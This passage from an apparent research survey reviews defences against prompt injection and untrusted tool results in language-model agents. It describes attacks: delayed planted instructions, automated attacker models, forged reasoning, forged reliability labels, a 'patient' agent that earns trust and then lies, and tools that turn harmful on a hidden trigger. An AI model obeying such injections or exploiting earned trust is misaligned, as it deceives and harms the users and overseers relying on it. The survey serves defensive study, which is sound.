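The evidence still has limits. The adaptive AgentDojo test had only 80 cases, so 8.8% means seven successful attacks. The search-based attackers also resemble the one used in training, because both use a language model to repeatedly rewrite the injection. Chen and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning and did not test it against human attackers. They also assume that the software has correctly labelled the untrusted text, and they exclude cases where the model should follow instructions in that text, such as when a coding agent has to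 obey a project's instruction file.

Attackers can also exploit the structure of the training examples. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted instructions designed to take effect only after a later message from the user. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, trained only on single exchanges, stopped every instruction meant to take effect immediately; without the training, 18.7% of these had succeeded. But 11.8% of the delayed instructions succeeded, all after the later message. By then, the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the message that triggered it was harmless and came from a trusted source.

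#### Retests at OpenAI

Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 mini before and after its hierarchy training, and offered bonuses for success. The attackers could refine their messages as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, up from 33). When the trained model also reviewed its own responses for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%.

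The researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack it. The attacker's success rate was low at first but climbed throughout its training. The hierarchy training had therefore made attacks harder to find but had not eliminated them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a system that trains an attacker and its defenders together. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defending models earn one when they resist it and complete the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer.

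GPT-Red also outperformed human attackers in at least one test. On scenarios it had not trained on, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' tests a year earlier, people as a group succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. If automated attackers have overtaken people, a test with only human attackers, like the one on GPT-5 mini, may make a model look safer than it is.

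The attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered included forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues studied. This attack's success rate fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Ye and colleagues had warned that such training might also make a model distrust its own reasoning. OpenAI found that ordinary abilities held up, which suggests that this did not happen to any great extent. But the finding does not show whether the model now identifies the source of the reasoning or only recognises this kind of forgery.

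OpenAI measured the 0.05% figure in new settings, but against the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. The figure therefore doesn't conflict with the much higher rate in a different test, where about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded against the newer GPT-6 Sol.

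## What distrust costs, and whether a good record can guide it

A model that doubts its inputs will reject some good ones. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes mathematics problems on which a tool returned the right answer but the model kept its own wrong one. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors in each of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets.

Rejecting a good tool can make answers much worse. In one test in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an agent's F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the reference answers, was 44.8 out of 100 with sound search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with shuffled ones. If each question's results were either all sound or all shuffled, the agent would do better without search only if more than about 56% of questions had shuffled results. Ignoring search altogether is therefore rarely sensible, and a model needs an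 efficient way to doubt only some of what it receives.

### When a check pays

We can illustrate the value of such a check by adding one to the worked example from the first view, where the model is right from memory with probability p = 0.80 and an honest tool is right with probability t = 0.99. The check flags a = 90% of forged returns and b = 5% of honest ones. The model answers from memory when a return is flagged and otherwise follows the tool. These numbers are again illustrative, and we assume every forged return is wrong.

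Out of 1,000 honest returns, the check flags 50. On average, the tool would have been right on 49.5 of these and memory on 40, so the check loses 9.5 right answers. Out of 1,000 forged returns, it flags 900, and memory is right on 720 of them. Following the tool would have given no right answers. If a share f of all returns is forged, the check pays when

f / (1 − f) > b(t − p) / (ap) = 0.0095 / 0.72,

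which means when f is above about 1.3%.

| Share of returns forged | Always follow the tool | Use the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| 1.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 95.4% |
| 30% | 69.3% | 90.2% |

At the threshold, about four flags in five are false alarms. The check still breaks even because a false alarm reduces the number of right answers by 0.19 on average, while a correct flag increases it by 0.80.

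The threshold falls when an attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If accepting a forged return is H times as bad as giving an ordinary wrong answer, the check pays when

f / (1 − f) > b(t − p) / (a(H − (1 − p))).

With H = 10, this is about one forged return in 930, and with H = 100, about one in 9,500. So a check that isn't worth running on trivia questions can be worth running on payments, even if attacks are very rare.

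The threshold rises if the check is less accurate or the model is right from memory less often. If the check flags 20% of genuine returns, it helps only above 5%. If the model is right from memory only 40% of the time, the original check helps only above 7.6%, because the model's memory is a poor substitute for the returns that the check flags. These figures leave out the time and money that the check takes.

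### Telling models to be sceptical

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions that a developer could add to a prompt. The first was to compare a tool's result with the model's prior knowledge and base the answer on that comparison. The second was to respond to a conflict with a different query, or another suitable check, that might turn up independent evidence against the result. The third was to tell the user about any unresolved conflict. The table shows six models' average accuracy when the tools returned correct results, and how often on average they adopted plausible errors.

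| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

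In search, the instruction to compare reduced adoption of the false answer the most, but it also lowered accuracy the most. The search figures slightly exaggerate the benefit, because the instructions changed which questions exposed the models to the false answer. On questions where a model saw the false answer both with and without the instruction, comparing cut adoption by 5.3 percentage points and verifying cut it by 4.0. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, comparing would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of searches returned false results, because it would gain 5.3 points on those searches and lose 3.3 on the rest.

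However, almost all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The average for the other five models barely changed. In the corrupted runs, the false answer also reached Qwen3-30B on only 49% of questions, down from 90%. The instruction to compare probably led it to search less and answer from memory, and it gets only 42% of the questions right from memory.

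Comparing an input with prior knowledge helps less when the model has little relevant knowledge. The comparison cut adoption of wrong inputs from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for fast-changing ones. In the summarising task, adoption fell from 33.0% to 11.4% for old novels, but only from 58.2% to 54.1% for papers newer than the models. Even for the novels, the added doubt reduced accuracy with correct summaries from 60.0% to 49.5%.

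Verifying is the safer default because it left accuracy almost unchanged or slightly higher. It might also work better in ordinary searches, where a second query can find an unaltered page. But the best instruction varied by model. With the code executor, verifying cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while comparing worked much better for GPT-5.4 mini.

### Checks that models skip and checks they overpay for

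A model told to verify its inputs must still decide when a conflict deserves a check. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared required and optional checks on 31 mathematics problems. A hidden program falsified at most one tool result per attempt. Without any check, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the affected problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the software made them review every answer before submitting it, both models solved all the affected problems.

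Two optional checking tools helped little, leaving accuracy between 79.3% and 84.6%. The models called one tool in only 7 of 54 affected attempts and the other in 19 of 55. When they called a tool, they nearly always reached the right answer, though they may have called it mainly when the error was easy to spot.

The required review led each model to reject a correct tool result in one of 31 attempts, which did not change its final accuracy. This rate is close to the 5% in the worked example, but the sample is far too small to establish it. The problems were also easy enough to solve without the tool. In 11 of 55 reviewed attempts, the model repeated the call and got the correct result, because the fault occurred only once. Repeating the call would not work against a persistent fault like the one in Yang and colleagues' test.

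Required checks can also be wasteful. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and chooses, over three stages, whether to delegate, check, help or take over. The prompt gives the cost of each action and the rules for when the partner fails, so the researchers could calculate the lowest-cost plan exactly.

In 32 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test a partner, but the best choice was not to. Six of the seven models repeatedly paid anyway, including Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet all six paid for it. Across the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision later. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided nearly all of these mistakes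 and chose the best action at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios.

Sonnet 5 therefore bought too many checks here, although it had accepted more than half of the plausible false answers in the search test. The difference may lie in how the task presents the choice. Chu and Huang showed the model its partner's reliability and the price of a test, whereas nothing in an ordinary search prompts the model to consider whether to check. A model that checks too much when asked about trust can therefore still check too little when it isn't asked.

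### Labels for reliability

A tool provider could label each result to show how far the model should trust it. Yang and colleagues added labels to false search results and instructed the same six models to consider them. A "low" reliability label reduced the average rate at which the models adopted the false answer from 75.4% to 70.3%, while the rate was 74.9% with a "high" label. With labels naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source, the rate was between 71.1% and 72.4%. When the label put a result's reliability at 0.10, the models still adopted the false answer 71.5% of the time.

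The labels had no clear effect without the instruction to consider them. The researchers labelled only false results, so we don't know how often a "low" label would make a model reject a true one.

An attacker may be able to forge the label too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists inflated and poisoned confidence scores among the ways to mislead agents that use such scores to decide which sources to believe. In Yang and colleagues' test, a forged "high" label would have helped an attacker little more than no label, but substituting it for a genuine "low" label would have removed most of the protection the "low" label gave. The software around the model should therefore attach the label, based on evidence that the sender of the result cannot change.

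### Predicting when the tool is wrong

Developers can build a gate, a separate rule that decides when to use the tool, instead of asking the model to weigh its evidence. Wang and Vemuri tried this after finding that their agent almost always repeated the classifier's label for a scientific paper. If enough of the linked papers with known subjects shared a subject, their gate used the answer from the agent with the lookup tool. Otherwise, it used the answer from the agent with the classifier.

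The gate raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the group where linked papers usually shared a subject, but cut it from 29% to 18% in the group where they seldom did. Overall accuracy went from 48.1% to 47.5%. A first run had suggested a gain of 7 points, but this disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples of papers.

They also trained a gate on four signals, which were how much the linked papers agreed, how much they disagreed, how many links there were and how confident the classifier was. The gate reached 49.6%. Choosing a method that gave the right answer whenever there was one would have reached 65.6%.

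To test whether a more sophisticated gate could do better, they estimated how much these four signals could help. For each paper, they found the 31 most similar papers in the other samples and used whichever method had worked best on those. This reached 53.7%, and a cruder version reached 50.8%. Using the signals therefore recovered between about a sixth and a third of the possible 17.5-point gain. On a second dataset, of Wikipedia articles, it recovered only 12% to 14%.

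Wang and Vemuri conclude that the main obstacle is missing information rather than a badly designed gate, though other signals might do better. Their upper limit is also generous because it counts every case where any method was right, even by luck. No gate could predict a lucky guess, so these signals may have recovered more than a third of the realistic gain.

A model's stated confidence is no better as the only signal. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) reports that confidence matched accuracy poorly, and that the mismatch varied by model and subject. Correcting the confidence scores alone reduced harmful actions only slightly. Combining the corrected scores with checks while the agent was working cut harmful actions to about 10–13% of the original number.

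### Earning trust and then exploiting it

When a model can't tell from a result whether it is wrong, the source's record might help it judge. Models can often tell from such a record how reliable a source is. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used past exchanges to identify the most reliable of four partners more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small Qwen3 models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

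A record is a good guide only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. Suppose a tool has returned 300 right results in a row. If its errors are random, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a tool with a 1% error rate would return 300 right results in a row only about 5% of the time. If an attacker controls when the tool returns a wrong result, the same record shows only that the attacker hasn't made it return one yet.

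In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had small groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one agent, the attacker, kept defending a wrong answer. As a defence, the system's owner asked every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers before the discussion. Each agent's trust score was its accuracy squared, so eight right answers out of ten gave 0.8² = 0.64. The software attached the scores to the agents' messages, with instructions to rely on the scores above all else.

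The table shows how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that they all got right without an attacker. The "patient" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly before it starts to lie. The last column shows the results when the scores are also updated on a random 20% of the later questions.

| Model | No trust scores | Frozen scores, simple attacker | Frozen scores, patient attacker | Updated scores, patient attacker |
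|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen scores worked well against the simple attacker but made the patient attacker far more dangerous than it would have been without scores. The patient attacker gets a score of 1 by answering perfectly during the warm-up, so it outranks any honest agent that made a mistake there. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because the attacker knows which questions are the warm-up.

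### What updating trust recovers

Updating the trust scores cut the patient attacker's average success rate across the five models from 73% to 22%. The average was also 22% without any trust scores, so the defence only returned the groups, on average, to where they had started. Two models ended up better protected than with no scores, and three ended up worse.

The updates also require questions with known answers. Owners generally don't have answers to the real questions they give the agents, so in practice some of the work must be disguised tests. Using only random updates, without a warm-up, removes the period that the attacker exploits, but trust then adapts more slowly. Against the simple attacker, this left an average success rate of 12%, compared with 7% for frozen scores.

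In this experiment, the attacker lied on every question after the warm-up, so the updates had many lies to detect. A more careful attacker could answer nearly everything correctly and lie only on the decision that matters. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on specific decisions may need a more sophisticated defence.

One response is to let trust rise slowly and fall quickly. *DynaTrust* (2026) represents each agent's trust as α/(α + β), where α counts evidence of good behaviour and β counts evidence of bad behaviour, and gives confirmed violations extra weight. For illustration, if both counts start at 1 and a violation counts ten times as much as a good action, an agent's trust after 50 good actions is 51/52, or 98%. One violation lowers it to 51/62, or 82%, and the agent then needs 158 good actions in a row to get back to 95%.

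A heavy penalty discourages repeated betrayals of trust, but it can also punish honest agents. If ordinary mistakes counted as violations in this example, an agent that was right 95% of the time would end up with a trust score of about 66%. The system therefore has to distinguish mistakes from malice. The penalty also comes too late if the first violation does all the damage, because trust falls only after a violation.

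### A tool that misbehaves only once

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that behave plausibly through three test calls and become harmful only when the final call meets a hidden condition. In one example, a search tool turns harmful if the call exports recent results with cross-checking switched off and no citations. A harmless version of the tool looks the same from outside. In each of the benchmark's 1,970 episodes, a guard must decide whether to allow the final call.

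The researchers built a guard called VISTA-Guard by training language models on these episodes. It converts the test calls into counts of warnings, mismatches and changed identifiers, and combines these with the details of the final call. The table compares it with other guards. The last column gives the share of forged returns above which each guard would be worth using, calculated by replacing the 90% and 5% in the worked example with that guard's error rates. This is only a rough guide, because blocking an action isn't the same as answering from memory.

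| Guard | Malicious calls allowed | Normal calls blocked | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, using Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| VISTA-Guard, using Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| VISTA-Guard on unfamiliar kinds of tool | 2.4% | 25.5% | 5.8% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, without training | 22.2% | 80.4% | 19.7% |
| Three existing safeguards | 100% | 0% | Never |

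The existing safeguards, which look for suspicious text or dangerous calls, found neither. GPT-5.4 blocked normal calls slightly more often than malicious ones. In the worked example, it would do a little worse than ignoring the tool. Ignoring the tool is worthwhile above 19.2%.

VISTA-Guard works because the malicious tools left traces of misbehavior during the test calls. In one episode, two of the three calls reported that a file's checksum had changed, a sign that its contents had changed too. A tool that left no such traces would be much harder to catch. When Yan and colleagues gave a version of the guard only the details of the final call, it blocked 89.0% of normal calls.

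More test calls can reveal more traces. In a separate test on 170 episodes, GPT-5.4 judged tools only by their behaviour in the test calls. After one or two calls, it allowed everything. After three, it blocked 56.5% of malicious calls and 29.4% of normal ones. It performed best overall after six. But each extra call takes time, and an attacker who expects six test calls can build a tool that behaves normally until the seventh.

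If attacks were rare, even the best guard would block many normal calls for each attack it stopped. With one malicious call in 1,000, the Mistral version would block about 52 normal calls for every malicious call it blocked. That may be acceptable if a block only means asking the user to confirm a large payment, but not if each block makes the agent abandon its task.
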